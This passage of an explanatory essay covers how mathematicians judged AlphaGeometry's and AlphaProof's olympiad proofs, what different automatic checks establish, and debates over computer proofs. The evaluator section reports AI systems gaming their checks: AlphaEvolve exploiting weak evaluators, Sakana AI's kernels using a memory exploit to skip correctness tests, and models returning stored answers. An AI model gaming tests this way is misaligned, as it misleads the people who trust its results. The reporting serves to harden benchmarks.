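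For matrices, one could check whether AlphaTensor's schemes have features that random walks rarely produce. Simple methods also produce different schemes from one another, so some differences would be weak evidence of a strange way of thinking. Kauers and Moosbauer's walks found about 64,000 schemes for 3 × 3 matrices with 23 multiplications, but missed some of the 17,000 that earlier researchers had found with SAT solvers. AlphaTensor's schemes would have to differ from both collections by more than the two collections differ from each other.

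## How mathematicians judged the olympiad proofs of AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Olympiad proofs have more readers than tables of matrix products, which few people will read closely enough to judge their style. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. The organisers write up several solutions to every problem, so anyone can compare a machine's proof with human proofs of the same statement.

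Google DeepMind has built two systems for olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry came out in January 2024 and works only on plane geometry. AlphaProof followed in July and writes its proofs in Lean, as it later did for one of the Kakeya constructions. Experts admired both systems. One called AlphaGeometry's output "clean", while another called AlphaProof's "incredibly ugly".

### Adding points to a diagram

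AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a deduction engine. The engine is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules of geometry, such as the conditions for two triangles to be similar, and some algebra for angles, ratios and distances. It derives every fact it can from the given ones. If the fact to be proved is not among them, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine runs again.

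The simplest example is a triangle with two equal sides, *AB* = *AC*, where the task is to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. The engine cannot find a proof using only the three corners, so the model adds *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. The triangles *ABD* and *ACD* now have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles at *B* and *C* are equal.

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the model without any human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine derive everything it could from each, and traced every derived fact back to the points it depended on. In about 9 million of the 100 million training examples, the proof used a point that the fact itself didn't involve, and the model learned from these examples which points are worth adding.

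On 30 past olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14. It solved 15 with points suggested by GPT-4, 18 with handwritten rules of thumb for adding points, and 25 with the trained model. The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. The model had evidently learned something about adding points that those rules did not contain.

AlphaGeometry also showed that a 2004 problem assumed more than it needed. The problem asks for a proof that a point *P* lies on the side *BC* of a triangle, and it takes another point, *O*, to be the midpoint of that side. AlphaGeometry's proof never used the fact that *O* is the midpoint. The resulting theorem is more general, but it only places *P* on the line through *B* and *C*, not necessarily between them.

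### The point that made a midpoint useful

AlphaGeometry 2 has a richer language for stating problems than the first version, and its engine is more than 300 times as fast. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solves 84 per cent of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54 per cent for the first version.

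They also gave it a trick that contestants use. Suppose two lines cross at *X*, and the task is to prove that *X* lies on a circle. It can be easier to add a point where the first line meets the circle, prove that this point is on the second line, and conclude that it is *X*. The first version could not do this because its engine did not allow two names for the same point.

The geometry problem of the 2024 olympiad begins with a triangle *ABC* and the centre *I* of its inscribed circle. *K* and *L* are the midpoints of *AC* and *AB*, and the line *AI* meets the circle through *A*, *B* and *C* again at *P*. *X* and *Y* are points on the line *BC* such that the line through *X* parallel to *AC* and the line through *Y* parallel to *AB* both touch the inscribed circle. The task is to prove that the angles *KIL* and *XPY* add up to 180°.

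AlphaGeometry 2 added a point *E* on the line *BI* so that angle *AEB* is a right angle. This makes *L* the centre of the circle through *A*, *B* and *E*, so *LA* = *LE* and angle *ALE* is twice angle *ABE*. Since *BI* bisects the triangle's angle at *B*, angle *ALE* equals that whole angle.

Triangle *IPC* has the same shape as triangle *ALE*. By a standard fact about inscribed circles, *PI* = *PC*, and the angle at *P* also equals angle *ABC*, because both angles stand on the chord *AC*. The midpoint *L* had no obvious connection with *P* until the model added *E*. These similar triangles now link them, and a second similar pair, *ABE* and *YBI*, brings in *Y*. The rest of the proof uses the angles and ratios of pairs like these.

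Using *E* is a good but fairly conventional idea. People who train for olympiad geometry would probably recognise the point, because it also lies on the line through *K* and *L*.

### One judge for the geometry

Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, judged the first version of AlphaGeometry on its solutions to the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 and 2015, and recommended full marks. A simple template had turned the engine's output into English. In *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024), Google DeepMind's announcement, Chen calls the output "verifiable and clean" and says AlphaGeometry reasons from angles and similar triangles "just as students do". He contrasts this with a hypothetical program that fills pages with coordinates and algebra.

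General-purpose language models tackled geometry with something like coordinate calculation, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). They were trained on a great deal of human mathematics, yet they used a method that contestants usually avoid as slow and inelegant. AlphaGeometry was trained on none, but its language has no coordinates, only statements such as "these points lie on a line" or "these angles are equal". Its proofs resemble a student's largely because people designed that language around the terms students use.

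Trinh and colleagues are less positive than Chen about the proofs' readability. They write that AlphaGeometry uses a "much lower-level toolkit" than people do, which makes its proofs harder to read. Its solution to a hard problem from 2015 adds three points to the diagram and takes 109 steps, and their paper prints a heavily shortened and edited version. So a reader would know every rule in the proof but still have trouble following it.

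AlphaGeometry's longest proofs were for the three problems on which contestants had scored lowest. Among the easier problems, proof length was unrelated to how hard people found each problem.

### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's game-playing method to proofs. The position in the game is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a proof step written in Lean, such as splitting the problem into cases. A language model proposes steps, a tree search explores them, and AlphaProof wins when Lean accepts the finished proof. Each success trains the model further.

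Training AlphaProof required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Lemmata's blog post on the proofs, *AlphaProof and the IMO*, points out that mistakes in translation did little harm, because a mistranslated statement was still something to prove or disprove.

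AlphaProof also kept training during the olympiad. It generated variations of the problem it was working on, tried to prove them, and learned from the successes until it could solve the original. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated many candidate answers and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one.

The table shows the results for the six problems of 2024, as Google DeepMind reported them in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

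| Problem | Field | Contestants who solved it | Machine result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | most | solved by AlphaProof |
| 2 | number theory | about a third | solved by AlphaProof |
| 3 | combinatorics | 8 | unsolved |
| 4 | geometry | most | solved by AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | combinatorics | about a third | unsolved |
| 6 | algebra | 5 | solved by AlphaProof |

The four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. People first translated the problems by hand into each system's language. AlphaGeometry 2 then needed 19 seconds for its problem, while AlphaProof took up to three days for a single problem. Contestants have nine hours for all six. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Timothy Gowers said that with so much time per problem, the contestants "would undoubtedly have scored higher".

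Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, graded the four solutions and gave them all full marks. Olympiad solutions are marked for correctness and completeness, so the scores are weak evidence about style. Google DeepMind quotes Gowers as calling it "very impressive" that the program could find "a non-obvious construction like this", but does not identify the construction. It could be the point *E* or the trick in Problem 2.

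*Nature* published the AlphaProof paper in November 2025 (Nature Asia, 2025). Eric Wieser, a member of the team, explained in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025) that the paper's proofs for the 2024 olympiad are the ones released the year before, without the comments that people had added.

### A familiar idea in an odd order

Problem 2 is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stays the same from some *n* onwards. The only such pair is *a* = *b* = 1.

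The key is to look at remainders after division by *ab* + 1. One way to think of this number is to break the rules and set *n* = −1. The two expressions then become

1/*a* + *b* = (*ab* + 1)/*a* and 1/*b* + *a* = (*ab* + 1)/*b*,

with *ab* + 1 in both. The problem doesn't allow negative powers, but the remainders of *a*ⁿ and *b*ⁿ repeat as *n* grows, so some large values of *n* behave just like −1.

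For *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, *ab* + 1 is 7, and the remainders on division by 7 repeat every six steps. At *n* = 5 the two numbers are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7, and the same happens at *n* = 11, 17 and so on. At *n* = 6 they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7, which also recurs every six steps. The greatest common divisor therefore never becomes constant.

The same argument works in general. When *n* behaves like −1 as an exponent modulo *ab* + 1, *ab* + 1 divides both *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a*. If their greatest common divisor eventually became constant, *ab* + 1 would also have to divide both numbers when *n* behaves like 0. They then leave the same remainders as 1 + *b* and 1 + *a* when divided by *ab* + 1, so *ab* + 1 would have to divide 1 + *b* and 1 + *a* too. But *ab* + 1 is larger than at least one of these unless *a* and *b* are both 1.

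AlphaProof found this argument, and Lemmata considers it close to the nicest of the official solutions. Epoch AI calls the proof "reasonably human-like". Most of the difficulty seems to be in thinking of *ab* + 1. Lemmata gave the problem to OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a general-purpose language model, about a dozen times without success, but the model solved it after a hint to consider *ab* + 1.

The order of the steps is less natural. AlphaProof first proves that if *ab* + 1 divides the settled value, then *a* = *b* = 1, and only then proves that *ab* + 1 does divide it. A person would be less likely to work out the consequences of a fact before establishing it, at least in a written proof.

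Lean users discussed the proofs in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a thread on their community's forum. Kevin Lacker guessed that AlphaProof so often writes that it "suffices" to prove something else because its search may find the middle of an argument first. It may then leave the steps in the order it found them, where a person would rearrange them for the reader. Jireh Loreaux suggested there was also a technical reason, since stating the intermediate goal gives Lean more information, which can make the next step easier to complete. Neither had seen how the system works, because Google DeepMind had not yet published the details.

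### Induction on the number 12

The strongest reactions were to AlphaProof's code. Floris van Doorn, an experienced Lean user, wrote, "Those formalized proofs are so incredibly ugly, it's amazing." He was also impressed that AlphaProof had solved the problems at all.

Van Doorn's main example was the opening of AlphaProof's proof for Problem 2, which uses induction. Induction normally proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for 0 and then showing that each case implies the next. AlphaProof applies it to the number 12, written as 10 + 2, which has nothing to do with the problem. The whole proof then takes place inside the case for 0, and the step from one number to the next is trivial because the statement to prove is identical to the one assumed.

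The notation is odd too. In Problem 6, where a person would write *u*(−*a*), AlphaProof adds two pairs of unnecessary brackets and several symbols that have no effect. Loreaux found syntax he had not known was valid. But he also admired some steps, in which AlphaProof called one of Lean's automatic methods for inequalities and gave it only the facts it needed.

Van Doorn had read only the first few lines when he gave his verdict. He thought a contestant who handed in the pointless induction would probably still get full marks. Lacker said, "It's not even wrong, it's just weird," and agreed that it was a matter of taste.

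Lacker explained the pointless steps by comparing them to the aimless moves that AlphaGo made in games it was already winning, since a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty. A few useless steps likewise don't make AlphaProof's proofs any less valid. Another user recalled that Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, once had a similar problem. Its developers largely fixed it, partly by training the network to predict how many moves were left.

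Language models sometimes give better answers if they can produce extra text first, even meaningless text, because it gives them more computation before the answer. Myers suggested that AlphaProof might have learned to insert "useless but harmless steps" for the same reason. If so, those steps would show where the proof was hard for AlphaProof, and Myers thought they would be worth studying. The idea is untested, but one could check whether AlphaProof solves fewer problems when its designers forbid such steps.

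Kim Morrison took the syntax as a sign that AlphaProof was more "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" and less "Gemini reading human proofs". Lemmata reports, however, that Google DeepMind first trained the model on human work, the mathlib library. Reinforcement learning may then have moved its style away from mathlib's, much as rewarding only correct answers made the school mathematics solutions in OpenAI's experiment unreadable.

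### How much comes from Lean

Problem 2 allows an unusually good comparison between a human's proof and AlphaProof's. Myers wrote Lean proofs of all three problems that AlphaProof had solved, and Wieser believed that he did so without looking at AlphaProof's versions. For Problem 2, Myers followed the official solution that Lemmata found closest to AlphaProof's, so the two proofs establish the same theorem in the same language and apparently use the same idea.

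Myers wrote his proof for mathlib's archive of olympiad problems, where reviewers expect clean and idiomatic code. Lean does not force anyone to begin with induction on 12, so that kind of oddness must come from AlphaProof. The oddness is also fairly shallow, since David Renshaw, another Lean user, explains a heavily cleaned-up version of AlphaProof's proof in a video.

Proofs in Lean can be long whether a person or a machine writes them. In late 2024, Myers wrote Lean proofs for the two problems that AlphaProof had not solved. The proof for Problem 5 was longer than any olympiad proof then in mathlib's archive or in a second large collection, and the proof for Problem 3 was longer still.

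Lean may also have influenced which problems AlphaProof could solve. Problem 5 is to find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters. People find the idea of a strategy natural, but in Lean one has to define an attempt, what the snail knows after several attempts, and a rule that turns this knowledge into the next attempt. According to Lemmata, the Google DeepMind team took more than a day just to state the problem in Lean.

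### Problem 6, case by case

The proof that differs most from human work is the one for Problem 6. It concerns functions *f* on the fractions for which, whatever *x* and *y* are, at least one of these equations holds:

*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y* or *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*).

The question is how many different values *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take for a single function, and the answer is two.

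People solve it by collecting general facts about *f*. They first show that *f* never takes the same value twice and that *f*(0) = 0. Then they set *y* = −*f*(*x*). The first equation becomes *f*(*x* + *f*(−*f*(*x*))) = 0, and since *f* is 0 only at 0, *x* + *f*(−*f*(*x*)) = 0. The second equation gives the same result directly. So *f*(−*f*(*x*)) = −*x* for every *x*, whichever equation holds. A full solution needs many more steps, some of them much harder to find.

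AlphaProof's proof instead applies the two equations repeatedly to particular values, and each "or" splits the argument into more cases until every case ends in a contradiction or the desired result. As far as Lemmata could tell, the proof establishes nothing general about *f*. Lemmata calls this "about as low of a 'low road' as a solution could possibly take". Epoch AI found that the proof resembles none of the seven solutions in the official guide, and describes it as something no human "would ever want to read, much less write".

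The two essays make the same argument and appear to have the same author, so they amount to one opinion. The author also relied on comments Google DeepMind's Lean experts added to the code. One of those experts explained on the forum that the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand otherwise".

Translation into English would change the notation of the Problem 2 proof, but not the structure of this one. Going through cases is still one of the oldest methods in mathematics. Contestants avoid doing it on this scale because they have only a few hours and limited patience, whereas AlphaProof had days of computing. The proof is therefore unlike human work in form and tiring to follow, though each step is elementary.

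### Gold medals in ordinary language

In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the model scored 35 points, enough for gold, and worked in ordinary language throughout. An OpenAI model also reached gold-medal level, as its developers discuss in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

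Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, said that graders had found Deep Think's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow", which nobody said about AlphaProof's code. His remark suggests that a system can solve very hard problems and still write for human readers, but Dolinar was summarizing the graders' impressions, and Google published the remark in its own announcement.

All the judges of the 2024 proofs knew that they were reading a machine's work, and nothing suggests that the 2025 graders did not. The 2024 judges were also very few. AlphaGeometry had one coach, and the others were two official graders and a handful of Lean users, most of whom commented within two days of the announcement. Myers's proofs would make a blind test possible. Someone could remove the comments from Myers's proofs and the machine's, give them the same layout, and ask Lean experts which are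 easier to follow. Because Lean's own tools can tidy the spacing and brackets, the test would also show how much of the ugliness is superficial.

The problems had changed as well as the language. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI judged that the five easier problems of 2025 all had a "just do what's obvious" style, which would make their solutions readable whoever wrote them. Deep Think did not solve the sixth, which was much harder, so there is no proof from that problem to compare with AlphaProof's long case analysis.

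## What the automatic check proves and where it fails

After Lean accepted AlphaProof's olympiad proofs, nobody had to worry that their ugly code hid a mistake. Most machine-found algorithms have no Lean proof but have passed some other automatic check. The table ranks the main kinds of check roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
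| Exact identity | a formula is right for every input | rounding in use, speed, whether a better formula exists |
| Every case of a finite problem | a program gives the right output for every input of that size | side effects, speed |
| Lean proof | a formal statement is true | whether the statement means what people intended |
| Interval arithmetic | an inequality holds despite rounding | cases too close to call |
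| Agreement to many digits | a formula is very probably right | a proof |
| Random tests | a program was right on the inputs tried | all other inputs |
| Simulation or timing | a design did well in one model or on one machine | other conditions |

All of them depend on someone having stated the problem correctly.

### Checking every cell

A matrix multiplication scheme is correct if the cubes for its products add up to the target tensor, and a computer can compare the two cell by cell. The tensor for 2 × 2 matrices has 64 cells, one of which belongs to *a*₁₁, *b*₂₂ and *c*₁₁. This cell should hold 0 because the textbook formula, *c*₁₁ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₁, does not include *a*₁₁*b*₂₂. For each of Strassen's seven products, the computer multiplies the coefficients of *a*₁₁, *b*₂₂ and *c*₁₁, and the seven results should add up to 0.

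| Product | Coefficient of *a*₁₁ | Coefficient of *b*₂₂ | Weight in *c*₁₁ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *m*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *m*₃ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| *m*₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *m*₅ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| *m*₆ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *m*₇ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The contributions of *m*₁ and *m*₅ cancel, so the total is 0, as it should be.

For 4 × 4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, and in AlphaEvolve's scheme each is a sum of 48 contributions. The computer can add these without rounding because the coefficients contain only whole and half numbers. If all 4,096 cells match, the scheme is correct for every pair of 4 × 4 matrices, which no number of worked examples could prove. Google DeepMind published improved schemes for 14 matrix sizes, and anyone can repeat the check on them.

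The result holds only for the arithmetic used in the check. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme passes only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. An exact scheme can still magnify rounding errors when a chip runs it with a limited number of digits. The target tensor could also be wrong. If a programmer had swapped the rows and columns of *C* when building it, a scheme could match every cell and still put its answers in the wrong places.

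Exact algebra can settle famous questions too. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map can be reversed whenever the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. Wang and colleagues note that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample in three dimensions. Checking a counterexample only requires multiplying out the determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place.

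### Do sorting tests need ties?

If a sorting routine only copies and compares numbers, its behavior depends only on their order. It handles 2, 9, 5 the same way as 10, 300, 40, so one test for each possible order covers every input.

AlphaDev's team tested its routines on 13 inputs, one for each way three numbers can be ordered when ties are allowed. Three different numbers have six orders. If exactly two are equal, there are three choices for the pair, and the remaining number can be larger or smaller, which gives six more. The last input has all three numbers equal.

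An ordinary sorting network would not need the seven tests with ties. Each step replaces two numbers with the smaller and the larger of them, so a tiny change in the input can make only a tiny change in the output. A network that correctly sorts 5 and 5.1, 5 and 5.01, and every closer pair must therefore also sort 5 and 5 correctly.

Routines made of conditional moves need tests with equal values. Suppose a routine for two numbers has one group of instructions that writes *A* and then *B* if *A* is smaller, and another that writes *B* and then *A* if *A* is larger. It passes the tests for both orders but writes nothing when given 5 and 5.

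The number of possible orderings, including ties, rises to 75 for four numbers, 541 for five and 545,835 for eight, but a computer can still easily try them all. A routine for *up to* five numbers must also be tested on shorter lists. Testing every ordering doesn't work for AlphaDev's VarInt routine, because its result depends on a number's digits rather than on how the number compares with others. There are about 18 billion billion 64-bit numbers, far too many to try.

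Even a complete set of tests covers only what the tester checks. A routine could return the right three numbers and also overwrite a fourth that the rest of the program needs. Tests on plain numbers also cannot show whether tied records stay in their original order. If a program sorts people by age, two 40-year-olds may swap places, which matters to some users.

### Touching circles and gaps between test points

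Two circles in a packing do not overlap if their centres are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. Squaring both sides removes the square root:

(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² ≥ (*r*₁ + *r*₂)².

If all the coordinates and radii are fractions, a computer can check this exactly. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so it can give the wrong answer when circles touch or nearly touch.

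Interval arithmetic deals with this by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every number and always rounding outwards. Suppose two centres are √2 apart, which lies between 1.4142 and 1.4143. The circles certainly don't overlap if their radii add up to 1.4140, and certainly do if they add up to 1.4145. At 1.41425 the check is inconclusive, and the computer has to work out more digits. If the radii add up to exactly √2, no number of digits will be enough. Good packings contain many touching circles, so in practice one can shrink every circle slightly and check the smaller ones, which lowers the score by a tiny amount.

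Some problems impose a condition at infinitely many points, for example that a function must never be negative. A poorly designed evaluator may check only a grid of points. The function (*x* − 0.1)(*x* − 0.2) is zero or positive at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and every later tenth, but it is −0.0025 at 0.15. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited such evaluators. An evaluator that uses interval arithmetic can bound the function over the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.2. The bounds here would be −0.01 and 0, so the evaluator could not certify the function as non-negative.

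People can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a suitable form for the answer. For example, one task combines a function with a sliding copy of itself. If the function is a row of bars of equal width, the combined curve consists of straight pieces, so its peak must be at one of the joins, and the evaluator can check them all.

### The statement that Lean checks

A Lean proof can cover infinitely many cases, as it did for the Kakeya construction. Lean's trusted core is small enough for people to write independent versions of it and use them to recheck proofs. An author can add an unproved assumption as an axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

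Someone still has to check that the proved statement covers everything the program should do. For a sorting program, they might use Lean to check a proof that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns 0, 0, 0 satisfies this. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. For the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. The claim that *n* − 1 + 1 = *n* is therefore false for *n* = 0, where the left side equals 1. Dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that overlooks these rules may be false, or it may be much easier to prove than the intended problem, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the easier statement.

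People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Getting the statement right can still be hard. Google DeepMind's team spent more than a day stating the snail problem. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, HorizonMath, does not use Lean or require proofs. They say people would have to write the Lean statements carefully before proof problems could be added.

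### Twenty matching digits

For many of its problems, HorizonMath settles for strong evidence. Its evaluator normally compares a model's formula with the known decimal to 20 digits. In one problem, the number is a complicated integral from a calculation in physics, equal to about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The formula agreed with the integral to 140 digits. That makes a coincidence hard to believe, but it is not a proof. Wang and colleagues also give a derivation, which transforms the integral step by step into the formula.

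Coincidence is a smaller problem than answers that match for the wrong reason. A program can match every digit by calculating the integral numerically, but mathematicians learn nothing new from that. HorizonMath forbids this and uses a language model to look for violations. One version of GPT-5.6 gave 50 answers that matched numerically but broke the rules, and solved only 10 problems within them. Wang and colleagues admit that the language model may miss subtle loopholes or reject unusual but legitimate answers.

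### Random tests and simulators

Random tests can also be strong evidence if mathematics limits how a candidate can fail. Suppose a matrix scheme is tested on two matrices filled with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. If the scheme is wrong, at least one entry of its answer differs from the correct one by a polynomial of degree two. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, this polynomial has at most a two-in-a-million chance of being zero on random inputs. A wrong scheme therefore has at most a four-in-a-trillion chance of passing two independent tests.

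No such theorem applies to programs in general. A program can be right on a million random lists and crash on an empty one.

A simulator may use realistic inputs, but it tests a design only against a model of the world, as with the gravitational-wave detectors. A test on real hardware covers only that hardware, and both Thompson's evolved circuit and AlphaTensor's fastest schemes performed worse on other hardware.

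### What the search does with a weak evaluator

A search that keeps whatever scores best tends to find the gaps in its evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". In some of their experiments, the scoring relied on answers from a cheap language model, and AlphaEvolve exploited that model's unreliability.

They also found that the results depended heavily on the choice of evaluator. AlphaEvolve sometimes drifted towards stable but trivial solutions, so the researchers had to design evaluators that ruled them out. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the search was faster and more successful with a score based on the distances between the cylinders than with the obvious score, which is the number of touching cylinders, with an infinite penalty for illegal arrangements. The obvious score gives no credit for a near miss.

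Under the better score, an arrangement with tiny gaps does almost as well as a real solution. A score that guides the search well may therefore be a poor final check, so it is safer to keep the two separate.

### Sakana AI's speed-ups

The best-known failure of an evaluator involved kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks, each written in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Its evaluator runs a candidate kernel and the PyTorch version on the same random inputs, checks that their outputs match within a small tolerance, and measures how long the kernel takes.

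In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system that used language models to write kernels. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times across those 186. On some tasks the speed-up was 50 times or more. The company also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

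Within days, outsiders had tried and failed to confirm the speed-ups. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes Sakana AI's admission that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised and said it had closed many of the loopholes. Before publication, it had discarded some early results because the system had been reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

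Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes several similar flaws. A kernel may do nothing and still pass, because the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the PyTorch version's correct answer. A kernel may also do some work that the timer misses. The natural fixes are to clear the memory before each test and to stop the timer only when all the work is finished.

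In Sakana AI's September follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they left out the more than 80 tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49 times.

Some of those tasks have correct outputs so close to zero that a kernel returning only zeros could fall within the tolerance. Others have outputs that barely change with the input. One task has a step that converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, but the list contains only one number, so the result is always 1. A kernel that skipped the earlier steps and hard-coded the 1 was about 124 times as fast as PyTorch. That kernel is correct for the task as written, and the fault is in the problem statement.

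Another excluded task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one, whose entries are all zero except along the diagonal. The kernel multiplies each row by one number, which is correct for every input and 51 times as fast as the PyTorch version. This speed-up is real, but it is due more to the wasteful PyTorch baseline than to the quality of the kernel. The average of 1.49 therefore leaves out some valid gains, though the 3.13 is clearly too high.

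Lange and colleagues built a benchmark that tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, and measures time in more than one way. They also tested kernels on input sizes not used in the search. Kernels for two simple tasks lost speed on the new sizes, while those for a more complex task kept their advantage.

### Newer evidence from 2026

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) adds a check based on physics. If a chip can move 3,000 gigabytes a second and a task requires moving 3 gigabytes, no kernel that does the whole task can finish in less than a millisecond. The researchers rejected any kernel that ran more than 10 per cent faster than such a limit. This caught few kernels, because most of the invalid ones were not that fast. A language model that reviewed the code caught many more.

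In one set-up, GPT-5.2's average speed-up was 5.34 times without the filters and 2.85 times with them. Part of such a gap can come from valid programs that only called PyTorch's own routines, which the researchers excluded because they were studying new kernels. But GPT-5.2 also returned fixed or stored answers in more than 100 of the 2,360 attempts in each set-up. Weaker models rarely did this. Once the system had found a shortcut, it tended to reuse it in later attempts at the same task.

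Telling GPT-5-mini not to cheat did not reliably reduce cheating. With the instruction, the number of kernels flagged for cheating fell in two set-ups and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95.

They also accepted kernels with flaws that did not affect the measured speed. Some of these kernels stored a network's weights on the first run and reused them, which gives wrong answers if someone later changes the weights. Flaws like this are one reason engineers should review such code before using it.

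The same researchers had a language model review the fastest kernels in Sakana AI's archive for 57 tasks, moving on to the next fastest whenever it rejected one. It found acceptable kernels for 52 of the tasks, with an average speed-up of 1.13 times. The review relied on Sakana AI's own timings and did not involve running the kernels. Even so, it suggests the system produced some real improvements, most of them small.

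Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that after people patch known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) tries to automate the repairs by having a language model alternately attack an evaluator and patch it. The researchers tested the patched evaluator on one KernelBench task, using 15 publicly reported ways of cheating, and by the eighth round none of them worked. But some patches were so strict that legitimate solutions also failed, possibly because the researchers had checked each patch against only one correct solution.

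## Trusting a correct result that nobody understands

Some automatic checks are so reliable that nobody seriously doubts the results they accept. Mathematicians can then be certain that a statement is true with no idea why. Philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour.

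### The four-colour theorem

Appel and Haken's proof begins by supposing that some maps need five colours and taking the smallest of them. Suppose this map has a region with only three neighbours. The map without that region is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the missing region, so the full map does not need five. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore has no such region. A similar argument rules out regions with four neighbours. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours, so only the case of five remains.

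Appel and Haken replaced that case with nearly 1,500 larger patterns of regions. They showed, largely by hand, that the smallest exception would have to contain at least one of the patterns. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to confirm that the exception could not contain any of them.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts this result has changed what counts as a proof. He described traditional proofs as convincing, expressible in formal logic and "surveyable", meaning that a person can go through the whole argument. Nobody can go through 1,200 hours of computing, so accepting that part of the argument means trusting that the computer worked properly. Tymoczko compared this to relying on an experiment.

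Tymoczko also imagined mathematicians on Mars who admire a genius called Simon. Simon first proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to justify new ones just by saying that he has checked them. The Martians accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have much better evidence that computers are reliable. He wanted mathematicians to admit that they knew the theorem partly by experiment, not to reject it.

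Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that experience had always played a part in proof, since someone who relies on a long hand calculation also assumes that the person who did it was careful and competent.

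In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. People no longer had to trust special-purpose programs or long hand calculations, but they still had to trust Coq's core and the machine it ran on. Tymoczko's point about experiment therefore still holds, though anyone can now repeat the experiment with little room for error. Gonthier's proof still had to go through hundreds of patterns, so it made the theorem more certain but not much easier to explain.

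### Doubts about packing balls

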